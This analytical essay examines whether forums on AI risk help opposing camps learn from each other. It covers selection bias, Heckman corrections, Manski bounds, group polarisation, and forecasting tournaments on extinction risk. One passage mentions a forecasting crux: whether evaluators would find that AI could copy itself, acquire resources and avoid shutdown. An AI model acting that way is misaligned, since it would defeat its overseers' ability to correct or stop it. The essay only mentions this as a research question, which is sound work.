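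The maximum possible change is even lower if the organisers count only people who switch from refusing to sign the statement to signing it. Eighteen of the 20 participants would have signed on arrival, so at most two could switch. If both did, the organisers could accurately report either that 10 per cent of participants changed their minds or that everyone who could have switched did. Organisers should therefore report how many people could have switched as well as how many did.

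A coarse questionnaire can make it look as if only doubters learned. Suppose it offers four boxes: 0–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100. A moderate who moves from 50 to 60 goes up a box. A believer who moves further, from 80 to 95, stays in the top box, so the questionnaire records no change. This omission would be serious at a within-coalition forum, where the framework predicts that learning reinforces what people already believe.

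Limits on a scale can also conceal patterns in who learns. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, illustrate this with 54 cases relating crime severity to sentence length. When they raised every sentence length below 9 to 9, the line that best fit the cases became flatter, so severity seemed to matter less than it did. A ceiling has the same effect at the other end. If hours of discussion made everyone more certain, but many people had already given the highest answer, a researcher would underestimate its effect.

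A ceiling only limits upward movement. The believers had 80 points of room to become less worried, so the ceiling can't explain why none of them did.

### Leaving early and declining to sign

Selection continues after the forum opens. If some people leave before the final questionnaire, the respondents are a selected group of attendees. If only some respondents sign the statement, the signatories are a selected group of respondents.

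In a slightly different version of the example, one moderate moves from 50 to 70, and the other stays at 50 and leaves at lunch. Their average change is still 10 points, and the gap between the whole camps still closes by only 0.4. But the only doubter who completes the final questionnaire has moved 20 points. Comparing the people present at the start with those present at the end would therefore show the gap falling from 30 points to 10, twice the true reduction among everyone who attended.

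The errors from each stage add up. If the 48 absent doubters would not have moved, the average change for the whole camp would have been 0.4 points. Attendance raises the observed figure from 0.4 to 10, and the early departure raises it to 20, for a total error of 19.6 points. Errors can also cancel. If the committed representatives attend and then the least persuadable of them leave, the final figure may be close to the truth by accident, but nobody could tell that from the figure alone.

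A group can appear to learn when nobody in it has changed their mind. If both moderates left without moving from 50, the group's average would rise from 77 to 80. That 3-point increase is larger than the 1-point increase in the original example, where two people did change their minds.

Signatures cause a more direct problem. Bushway and colleagues distinguish explicit selection, which depends on the outcome under study, from incidental selection, which depends on something else that may be related to it. Attending a forum is usually incidental selection, because people go for the prestige, the influence or the company. Signing is close to explicit selection, because the people who agree with a text are the ones who sign it, so a reader can learn almost nothing from their unanimity.

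Signatures also don't measure how much people's views changed. A believer who learned nothing at the forum would sign, while a doubter who moved from 10 to 50 would still refuse, despite having learned more than anyone else there.

The simplest protection is to keep everyone who attended in the calculation. Organisers can ask for ratings on arrival, send the final questionnaire to people who left early, and report results for the whole original group. Some people will still not reply, but readers will be able to see how many.

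### Heckman's correction

A researcher who has no results for absent people can try to estimate the selection error and subtract it. The best-known method, Heckman's, models the outcome and the selection as two linked equations. For a forum, one equation would describe how far people's beliefs move and the other who attends. If unrecorded traits such as curiosity affect both, the attendees' average will be wrong.

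In the first step, the researcher estimates each invited person's probability of attending from information such as their profession and how far away they live. She converts that probability into a correction term called the inverse Mills ratio, which is zero when a person is certain to attend and grows as attendance becomes less likely. The assumption is that someone who attends despite a low probability must have an unusual reason for coming. In the second step, she estimates how the attendees' belief change varies with the correction term and subtracts the part associated with it.

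Suppose that the doubters' camp has 2,000 members, half of whom live near the venue, and that the organisers invite all 2,000. Half of the nearby doubters attend, and their ratings rise by an average of 6 points. Only a tenth of the distant doubters attend, and their ratings rise by an average of 10.8 points. The unweighted average rise for all 600 attendees is 6.8 points.

If living far away has no effect on how much a person would learn, the two groups would have shown the same average change had everyone come, so the 4.8-point difference must be due to selection. Presumably the journey put off the less curious. For a group in which a share *p* attends, the correction term is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off its top share *p*, divided by *p*. The term is 0.80 for the nearby doubters and 1.75 for the distant ones. This difference of 0.95 corresponds to 4.8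 points of change, or about 5 points per unit. Subtracting 5 × 0.80 from the nearby group's 6 points leaves 2, and subtracting 5 × 1.75 from the distant group's 10.8 leaves about 2. The average doubter would therefore have moved only about 2 points, less than a third of the plain average.

Distance is essential to this calculation because it affects attendance but not belief change. Statisticians call a factor with this property an exclusion restriction. An analyst who ignored selection would see distant doubters learning more and might conclude that long journeys make people more willing to change their minds. Heckman describes the same error in research on women's wages. Having children affects whether a woman has a job, so it may appear to affect the wages of women who work, even if it has no effect on what employers would pay.

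The calculation can run without such a factor, but the result then depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Bushway and colleagues reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used the correction and found only four with a potentially valid exclusion restriction. They warn that without one, the correction term may be so similar to the other variables that the estimates become very imprecise. They also list applying the two-step method to yes-or-no outcomes as a common mistake, so the method is unsuitable for estimating the share of people who learned.

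A factor that meets the condition is hard to find for an AI forum. Distance from the venue might not meet it, because people who live nearby may also be close to the large AI companies and work for them. A clash with a teaching timetable set before the invitation went out is more promising, though it would apply mainly to academics. Invitations allocated by lottery would be better than either.

Even a factor that affects who takes part but is unrelated to the outcome may not be enough to correct for selection. The Norwegian survey assigned higher incentives at random, so they were very unlikely to be related to whether people had jobs before the lockdown. According to official records, 57% of the population had been employed. Dutz and colleagues found that a Heckman model estimated 83%, which was less accurate than simply using the rate among participants. They attribute the error to the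 model's single scale of willingness to take part, which doesn't fit a population where some people refuse and others never see the invitation. They then built a model with separate scales for these two reasons for not taking part, and its results were more accurate.

The correction also requires information about people who stayed away. Heckman calls a sample "censored" if the data allow a researcher to estimate how likely a person was to be in it, and "truncated" if they do not. An attendance list on its own is a truncated sample. To make it censored, the organisers would have to release the full invitation list.

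### Manski's worst-case bounds

As with the people who did not answer Field's survey, a researcher can work out the most extreme possibilities for what absent people would have done rather than guess. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed how much one can learn this way without assuming anything about why people are missing.

In the original example, two of the 50 doubters attended and both learned. If none of the other 48 would have learned by attending, the share of doubters who would is 2/50, or 4%. If all 48 would have, the share is 100%. Observations at the forum can't rule out any figure in between.

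For a yes-or-no outcome like this, the gap between the two bounds always equals the share of people who were missing, here 96 percentage points. If one of the two attendees had learned, the range would be 2% to 98%, and if neither had, it would be 0% to 96%. A more careful questionnaire wouldn't narrow the range. To bring it down to 20 points, 40 of the 50 doubters would need to attend.

The same reasoning works for scores on a scale with a minimum and a maximum. If the 48 absent doubters had attended, they could all have finished at 0 or all at 100. The average change for the whole camp would therefore lie between a fall of 17.6 points and a rise of 78.4.

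Bounds also show that a lopsided forum reveals little about which camp is more open to learning. Both doubters who attended moved up, and none of the 18 believers who attended moved. But 32 of the 50 believers were absent, so the share of believers who would learn is between 0% and 64%. The doubters' share could be anywhere from 60 percentage points lower than the believers' to 100 points higher, so we can't conclude from this forum that doubters are more open-minded.

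The ranges are narrower when fewer people are missing. Manski used a study of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men and tried to find them again six months later. They located 64, of whom 21 (33%) had a home, but the share for all 106 could be anywhere from 20% to 59%. The researchers found 14 of the 31 women, and the range for women was 10% to 65%. These ranges are frustratingly wide, but they rule out some claims, such as that only a tenth of the men had found homes or that three quarters had.

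#### Narrowing the range

Extra assumptions narrow the range but may make it wrong. If a researcher assumes that no absent doubter would have become more sceptical, and that the absent doubters would on average have moved no further than the two who came, the camp's average change lies between 0.4 and 10 points, instead of between −17.6 and 78.4. These assumptions sound reasonable, but they rule out, without testing it, the possibility that the absent doubters had more to learn.

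The Norwegian survey also shows that narrowing the bounds can make them wrong. The worst-case bounds for employment before the lockdown were 30% and 83%, which included the true figure of 57%. Dutz and colleagues then used the random incentives and added an assumption that participants had either higher or lower values than nonparticipants, whichever the data indicated. The resulting ranges were much narrower but missed the truth for all six outcomes they tested.

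Better data can narrow the range without this risk. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) proposes combining worst-case bounds with double sampling, in which researchers choose some of the missing people at random and make a special effort to reach them. Suppose 40 people attend a larger forum, 30 return the final questionnaire, and 12 of those learned something. The share who learned is between 30% (12 of 40) and 55% (22 of 40). The organisers then pick five of the ten missing people at random and reach four, one of whom learned something. Each of the five stands for two missing people, so the range shrinks to between 35% (14 of 40) and 40% (16 of 40), though choosing only five adds some uncertainty.

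This works for people who attended and left, because they can report how much their beliefs changed, but not for people who never came. A survey of the 48 absent doubters could show where they stand now, and so correct a false impression of agreement in the field or of the gap between the camps. But it couldn't show how much attending the forum would have changed their views.

### Whether the forum caused the change

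Selection also affects conclusions about whether the forum caused what participants learned. The moderates might have moved from 50 to 60 that week anyway, for example because of a news story about an AI accident. Manski points out that people often confuse this problem with missing results. Here the researcher knows the two moderates' final ratings but not the ratings they would have given if they had stayed at home.

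Worst-case bounds are less helpful for this question. The moderates finished at 60, and without the forum they could in principle have finished anywhere from 0 to 100, so the forum's effect on them lies between a fall of 40 points and a rise of 60. Manski shows that when people choose whether to take part, bounds like these limit the size of an effect but generally don't determine whether it is positive or negative.

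The 10-point figure is correct only if the moderates would otherwise have stayed at 50. A researcher could test this by following similar doubters who did not attend. If they also moved to 60 that week, the forum probably caused little of the change.

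## Does the mix of participants change what people learn?

When people who already agree discuss a question among themselves, they often come away with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Social psychologists call this group polarisation. The term describes a shift within one group, whether or not an opposing group exists.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied this effect with 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. ("Deliberation Day" is a proposed American holiday for voters to meet and discuss a coming election.) Participants met in small groups with people from their own city and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each person privately recorded their opinions before and after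 the discussion.

Talking mainly made people more extreme. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike. The two cities' views therefore moved further apart, although nobody from Boulder had argued with anybody from Colorado Springs.

An observer at only one of these meetings would have seen agreement growing. The same could happen with AI. Suppose that people who believe in catastrophic risk and people who doubt it meet separately. The believers' average rating of the risk rises from 80 to 85 on a 100-point scale, and the doubters' falls from 20 to 15. Both organisers could truthfully report that their participants had moved closer to a consensus, even though the gap between the two groups had grown from 60 points to 70.

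Researchers usually explain group polarisation in three ways. First, in a room of liberals, most of the arguments people think of favour the liberal side, so each member hears new reasons for her own view and few against it. Second, people compare themselves with the rest of the group. Someone who thought of herself as a committed environmentalist may shift her position when she finds that everyone else is more committed. Third, people who are unsure of a view tend to state it cautiously, and they become bolder when they hear others agree.

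If participants changed their views mainly because they heard new arguments, they learned something, though from a one-sided selection, and an organiser could help by circulating the best opposing papers. If they changed their views to keep their standing in the group, extra reading would help less. The Colorado participants changed their private answers, so they were not merely going along with the group in public. But someone who has just spent hours with allies may still want to fit in when filling in a form alone.

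The experiment is fairly good evidence that the discussions caused the change. Little time passed between the two sets of answers, and a news story that pushed everyone the same way could not explain why the cities moved in opposite directions. But no group mixed people from the two cities, so the experiment cannot show how they would have affected each other's views.

#### Deliberative polls

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, differ from the Colorado discussions in several ways. Organisers invite a random sample of the public to spend a day or more on an issue. Participants read briefing materials that aim to present each side fairly, talk in small groups with a trained moderator, and question experts who disagree. They answer a private questionnaire at the start and the end, and nobody asks the group for a verdict. Opinions often change, but groups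 do not regularly move towards the extreme they started closer to.

The mix of people may explain this, but so may other differences. The Colorado groups also lacked the balanced briefing and the moderator, and they had to try to reach a group decision. Many AI forums also seek a group decision, even if their guests disagree, because the organisers hope to finish with a joint statement.

### Forums on climate and forestry

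Organisations that lobby professionally have more at stake than citizens who discuss affirmative action for an afternoon. Wagner and Ylä-Anttila surveyed organisations involved in Irish climate policy in late 2013. They drew up a list from policy documents and kept the organisations that most of their four expert advisers thought important. Of the 57 on the final list, 52 responded. Each organisation rated 26 policy ideas on a five-point scale, so the researchers could calculate how far apart any two organisations' views were. Each also named the organisations that gave it reliable policy advice, those it regularly cooperated with, and those that ran forums it took part in.

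At the eight best-attended forums, organisations could meet others from across almost the whole range of opinion. The Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, attracted 19 other organisations, the environment department 16, and the Environmental Protection Agency 15. But fewer than half of the organisations took part in any forum, and fewer still took part in several.

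Organisations that attended mostly took advice from outside the forums. Wagner and Ylä-Anttila estimate that shared beliefs roughly doubled the odds that one organisation took advice from another, and roughly quadrupled the odds that the two advised each other. Advice also tended to circulate within small clusters whose members had advisers in common. Meeting at forums made no detectable difference to who took advice from whom, and they conclude from this that the forums were not enabling policy learning.

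That conclusion is a little too strong. The estimate for forums was statistically insignificant, so the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero, but this doesn't show that there was no effect. They also counted two organisations as meeting if both named the same forum organiser. A farming body and a green charity that attended different events at the same think tank would count, even if they had never been in a room together. Finally, the model held regular cooperation constant. If meeting at forums leads organisations to cooperate, and cooperation leads them to seek advice, the estimate for forums would exclude that indirect effect.

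Asking about "reliable advice" is also a strict test of learning. An energy company might learn at a forum why campaigners oppose a subsidy, and change its proposal as a result, without describing the campaigners as reliable advisers. The survey took place only once, so it could not detect a change of belief.

A similar study in South Africa had a more encouraging result. In *On the Acoustics of Policy Learning*, Malkamäki, Wagner and colleagues (2019) applied the same type of model to organisations concerned with tree plantations. The more forums two organisations both attended, the more likely they were to exchange information, and this was also true of exchanges with trusted partners. Organisations still preferred information from others who shared their beliefs.

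The two results may not conflict, since exchanging information is easier than accepting advice. It is also unclear whether the South African forums caused the exchanges. Organisations that already talk to each other may choose the same events, or hear about them from each other.

Malkamäki and colleagues warn that attending forums together may not break up echo chambers when those echo chambers are strong and many forums are polarised. One reason is that a lopsided forum can increase the flow of information and still mostly connect people who agree. In a forum of 18 believers and two doubters, only 36 of the 190 possible pairs contain one of each. If every pair is equally likely to stay in touch, 81% of the new contacts will be between people from the same camp. With ten believers and ten doubters, 100 of the 190 pairs are mixed, so just over half of the new contacts would be too.

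### Fish farming, belief diversity and trust

In *Fostering Learning through Collaboration* (2014), Leach, Weible and colleagues looked more directly at changes of opinion. They studied 121 participants in 10 local US partnerships that bring together growers, officials, scientists and environmental groups to discuss marine fish and shellfish farming, which divides coastal communities. People gained more knowledge where they considered the process fair and the other participants trustworthy, where participation was diverse, and where the science was more certain. Those who had gained knowledge were more likely to have changed their opinions on scientific or policy questions.

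Siddiki, Kim and Leach examined aquaculture partnerships again in *Diversity, Trust, and Social Learning in Collaborative Governance* (2017). "Relational" learning, which includes a better understanding of other people's perspectives, tended to be higher where participants' beliefs were more diverse and lower where their affiliations were. This matters for AI forums because their organisers often advertise a mix of companies, universities and governments without reporting what the participants believe.

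The main weakness of this evidence is that the 121 people were in 10 groups, so there are only 10 mixes to compare. One unusually friendly or quarrelsome partnership could noticeably change a correlation between a group's diversity and its members' learning. Trust may result from learning as well as encourage it, because people may come to trust someone who has taught them something useful.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

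The closest studies of opponents arguing about AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how people make predictions. Its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament brought together 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of short-term predictions. Participants estimated the chances of disasters caused by AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers, then tried to persuade each other.

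The experts and superforecasters had four months and incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side materially moved the other, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Their forecasts on AI did converge somewhat. AI experts began with a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and ended with 3%, while superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave these figures in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

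The gap between the experts and the superforecasters shrank by more than half, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about 8 times the superforecasters' at the end, down from 12 times at the start. Karger put little weight on the change, partly because news during the tournament may have affected the forecasts. He also said some of the discussions resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand", though others were very good.

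Dropout makes the results harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thought those who left would probably not have changed their forecasts much, but nobody can check. If AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, more than half of their final forecasts are missing, and the median for the original group could in principle have been any value.

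The experts who joined the tournament may already have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more willing to believe arguments about extinction. A commenter on an effective altruism website, ramekin, conjectured this because joining such a tournament was a stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already did this kind of thing.

The conjecture is plausible, but it is a guess. The commenter cited the high dropout rate as evidence that the experts had second thoughts about joining, but people also drop out because they are busy. A personality test could check the idea, as ramekin suggested. There is firmer evidence that the sample was unusual in a different way. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long taken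 AI risk seriously. Karger himself called the experts a convenience sample, made up of people who wanted to take part.

#### The trouble with very small probabilities

A separate survey raised doubts about what the forecasts measured. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the same estimates, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When the researchers showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million.

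That is a 600,000-fold drop, and nobody had offered an argument about AI. In later work, some respondents seem to have chosen the lowest number on the list, perhaps to mean "very unlikely". Experts' and superforecasters' answers might change less, but the institute had not tested them when Karger discussed the results. Until someone tests them, a small change in a tiny probability is poor evidence that an argument persuaded anybody.

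More agreement might not have made the forecasts more accurate, either. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. According to its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all the scored questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk. These results therefore don't show which group should have moved toward the other's view.

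### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Critics of the tournament suggested that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough, or that it had lacked experts who could make a good case for AI risk. The institute responded in April and May 2023 with a smaller and much more intensive project. The project used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and identify evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

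The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. All the sceptics had taken part in the tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The researchers chose people who had explained their forecasts well and seemed collaborative.

For the concerned group, the researchers looked for people likely to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

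Participants worked for eight weeks and received hourly pay. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which both tried to summarise the other's position. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when the discussion became combative.

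#### What happened to the forecasts

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The participants gave their forecasts in spring 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, and may think differently now.

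| Forecast | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Nearly all of the change came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs.

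The sceptics' forecasts did not move in a consistent direction. Five sceptics changed their minds and raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. The median forecast rose slightly while the mean fell, so whether they became more worried depends on which average you use.

It is unclear how much of the concerned group's change came from talking to sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation. The project may have prompted that thinking, so the discussions may have contributed to this change as well.

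Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, a topic that could easily have come up in the debates. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the third gave no reason. On a strict count, the project may therefore have persuaded between none and three of the 11. Nobody can narrow that range much without a similar group who followed the news that spring but did not join the project.

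#### Understanding without agreement

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of their opponents' arguments closely matched the opponents' own. For example, concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and sceptics knew that the concerned group doubted that anyone could reliably control AI's goals. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

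Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they had not engaged with each other, but acknowledge that deeper understanding might take longer. Karger was more confident in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, where he said there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. He is correct that no such evidence exists, but nobody has tried having the groups engage for that long.

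The groups also prepared differently. The researchers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The extra material was a reasonable response to critics who thought that superforecasters had not met the best arguments, but it was unlike the balanced briefing of a deliberative poll. The sceptics' lack of movement is also more striking because they saw more of the opposing case and spent more time on the project.

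However, these sceptics had already spent months in a tournament whose purpose was persuasion, and had still given low forecasts. People hearing the arguments for the first time might have changed their forecasts more.

#### What would have changed their minds

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's views of the long-term risk. They focused on questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to reduce a 22.7-point disagreement by only about 1.2 points.

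Part of the reason is mathematical. If someone's beliefs are consistent, her current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics thought a positive METR finding had only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their forecast about tenfold, to 1%.

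The sceptics were open to evidence, but they mostly wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group found such arguments more persuasive. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while members of the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been disastrous for others. Eight weeks of conversation could clarify these differences but not provide the evidence the sceptics were waiting for.

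For both groups, another informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to change their views only if important new information appears, though deference could also play a part. Either way, an invited sceptic who changes her mind may persuade other sceptics more than any number of believers would.

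#### Who was still missing

This group was more balanced than most AI forums, but only on the risk of extinction. The sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters. The researchers did not set out to recruit AI ethics scholars, accelerationists or industry sceptics, and they do not identify any in their account of recruitment. A superforecaster who considers extinction unlikely is a poor substitute for an engineer who thinks regulation will ruin her company, or a scholar who thinks the subject distracts from discrimination.

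Many of the sceptics were also worried about AI. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to AI causing a very bad outcome within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and a severe drop in wellbeing. Much of the disagreement was about when disaster might come and how complete it would be.

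Sorting participants by whether they agree that "advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe" might therefore put nearly everyone in the project on the same side. The participants disagreed about whether a catastrophe was likely this century, but perhaps not about whether one was possible. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the focus on extinction for a related reason. He or she largely shared the concerned group's estimates for extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction itself perhaps five times less likely.

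Referrals also shaped the concerned group, because Open Philanthropy staff recommended people who could present the case for concern clearly. That helped to answer the tournament's critics, but such people may be more practised at defending their views than the average person who worries about AI, and so harder to persuade. The researchers preferred collaborative people in both groups, which could bias the result in the opposite direction. The net effect on the forecasts is unknown.

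The project also tested a policy core belief, which the advocacy coalition framework expects to change rarely. Its main forecasts did not measure agreement on secondary matters such as reporting rules. Karger suggested the two sides might agree on policies such as legal liability for AI systems despite their different forecasts. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

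Scientists in adversarial collaborations also seem to have mixed experiences. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of that last group said that both theories had evolved, or that they now knew when each one applied. Comparing forecasts of a single event before and after a collaboration would not measure this kind of learning.

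### Necessary, sufficient or neither

People who disagree do not always persuade each other when they are put in a mixed group. In 2023, participants with very different forecasts were paid, had time and moderators, and understood each other's arguments well, but most of their disagreement remained. This single case does not show that mixing usually fails.

People can learn without a mixed group. Like-minded people can teach each other facts, and a person can learn from an opponent by reading her work. But only a forum that opponents attend can test the forum hypothesis.

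It is harder to say how much difference the mix makes. A researcher would need to assign people at random to like-minded or mixed groups, give every group the same materials, time and task, and measure people's beliefs before the meeting, just after it and several months later. If believers' average belief in the risk rose by 5 points in the like-minded groups and fell by 2 in the mixed ones, the mix would account for the 7-point difference, and the effects of news that affected everyone would cancel out.

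None of these studies isolated the effect of the mix of participants. The Colorado experiment gives good evidence that discussion among like-minded people changed their answers, but it had no mixed groups for comparison. A deliberative poll with a randomly chosen control group can show the effect of the whole event, but it cannot separate the effect of the mix of people from the effects of the briefing and the moderators. The Irish, South African and aquaculture studies found associations among people who had chosen their own forums. The two forecasting projects had the advantage of measuring beliefs before and after, but neither had a control group that followed the same news without the debate.

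Random assignment would show the effect of the mix only on people who are willing to join either kind of group. It would have to leave out people who would attend only with allies. For them, the best available evidence might be an experiment that varies what they read instead of whom they meet.

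## Should forums be broader, and how could they be recruited and reported?

Nobody has isolated how a forum's mix of participants affects what they learn there, so an organiser who prefers to invite allies can fairly ask why she should invite anyone else. There are good reasons to keep a forum narrow, but whether they justify a particular guest list depends on what the organisers want to say afterwards.

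### The case for narrow forums

A forum saves time when its participants share premises. Suppose 20 people have two days to decide how much computing power a developer may use before it must report a training run. They need to compare thresholds, work out how developers could evade each one, and estimate the cost of compliance. If four participants think the scheme is pointless because AI cannot cause a catastrophe, the group could easily spend both days arguing about that.

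Allies also need to coordinate. A union working out its negotiating position on workplace AI would be foolish to invite employers, and a safety group choosing which amendment to fight for needs the same privacy. Research can benefit from separation too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want safety and ethics researchers to work on shared problems, but accept that bringing the two communities together may be undesirable, because forcing a synthesis could dilute independent lines of inquiry.

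Giving each side equal seats can make a weak view look better supported than it is. If 95 of 100 specialists accept a claim and an organiser seats five people from each side, a journalist in the audience will see an evenly divided field. The problem is worse if one side knows less about the subject. Field found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe, and someone who has never heard an argument will struggle to rebut it.

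That finding may also arise because people read more about what already worries them. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had studied the arguments and could summarise them well, but they stayed sceptical. The dispute is also less lopsided than 95 to 5, since 43% of Field's respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Concern about giving a view too much weight is a good reason not to give half the seats to a fringe view, but a poor reason to leave out one that a large minority of the field holds.

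Finally, some guests may come to obstruct. Fischer and Leifeld distinguish participants who want to solve a problem from those who come to lobby for their own preferred solution. They also warn that if conflict is high or some positions are extreme, the need for consensus can prevent a decision. If each guest has an independent 5% chance of blocking a text, a group of 10 will agree about 60% of the time, and a group of 20 only about 36%. When unanimity is required, a company that profits from delay can block a text by sending one person. This is as much a reason to drop the unanimity requirement as to exclude opponents, because a forum that publishes majority and minority views gives nobody a veto.

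### What narrow forums cost

People who share an assumption can correct each other's calculations without testing the assumption itself. Suppose the 20 guests assume that only very expensive training runs produce dangerous abilities, and they set their reporting threshold accordingly. An engineer who works on small, cheap models might know of a counterexample, but the organisers left her out because she opposes regulation. The guests' agreement then adds little support for the assumption, since they all held it before they met.

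Another problem arises when somebody announces that "experts agree". Experts who did not attend can say the same day that they disagree, and a minister who relied on the announcement may then distrust the forum's sound technical advice as well. Fischer and Leifeld describe founders who set up forums mainly to legitimise goals they have already chosen, which some scholars call "policy-based evidence-making". An organiser with no such intention will still struggle to rebut the accusation if all her guests already agreed with her.

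### Matching breadth to the claim

These costs arise from particular claims, so organisers could start with the sentence they hope to publish and work back to the guest list.

| What the organisers hope to say | Who needs to take part |
|---|---|
| "If this risk is real, here is a workable safeguard" | People with the right technical skills, who may all accept the premise |
| "Our alliance wants this law" | The allies |
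| "Experts agree that the risk is real" | A fair sample of experts, including doubters |
| "Opponents learned from each other" | Opposing camps, who rate their beliefs before and after |
| "The public would accept this policy" | A cross-section of the public, including the people it would affect most |

A narrow forum is adequate for the first two claims. A sceptic can agree that a safeguard would work if the risk were real, and still doubt that it is. The problem arises when a press release leaves out that condition. Organisers can't control how politicians quote them, but they can put the condition in the same sentence as the recommendation, where it is harder to cut.

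A survey would usually be a cheaper and better way than a meeting to establish whether experts agree. If organisers hold a meeting for that purpose, each camp's share of the seats should roughly match its share of the field. A forum meant to help the camps learn from each other needs closer to equal numbers, so that more people meet someone they disagree with. Its organisers can avoid giving either side false weight by reporting each camp's answers separately, and never as a percentage of all attendees.

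Supporting the claim about the public would require entirely different participants. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected have a bigger say* describes a British survey of around 3,000 people in which that arrangement increased trust. The survey was about climate, but it gives some support to the unions and campaigners who wanted the people most exposed to AI's harms to have an equal say at Bletchley.

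### A climate assembly that recruited by attitude

The most useful precedent for a broader forum comes from climate policy. In 2019, six House of Commons committees commissioned a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations. Its members met over six weekends in early 2020 to consider how Britain should reach its target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050.

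Organisers usually choose an assembly by lottery, or "sortition". *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains that, in practice, they invite a large random sample and then choose the members from those who volunteer. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes the pool of volunteers as usually highly self-selected, both demographically and ideologically.

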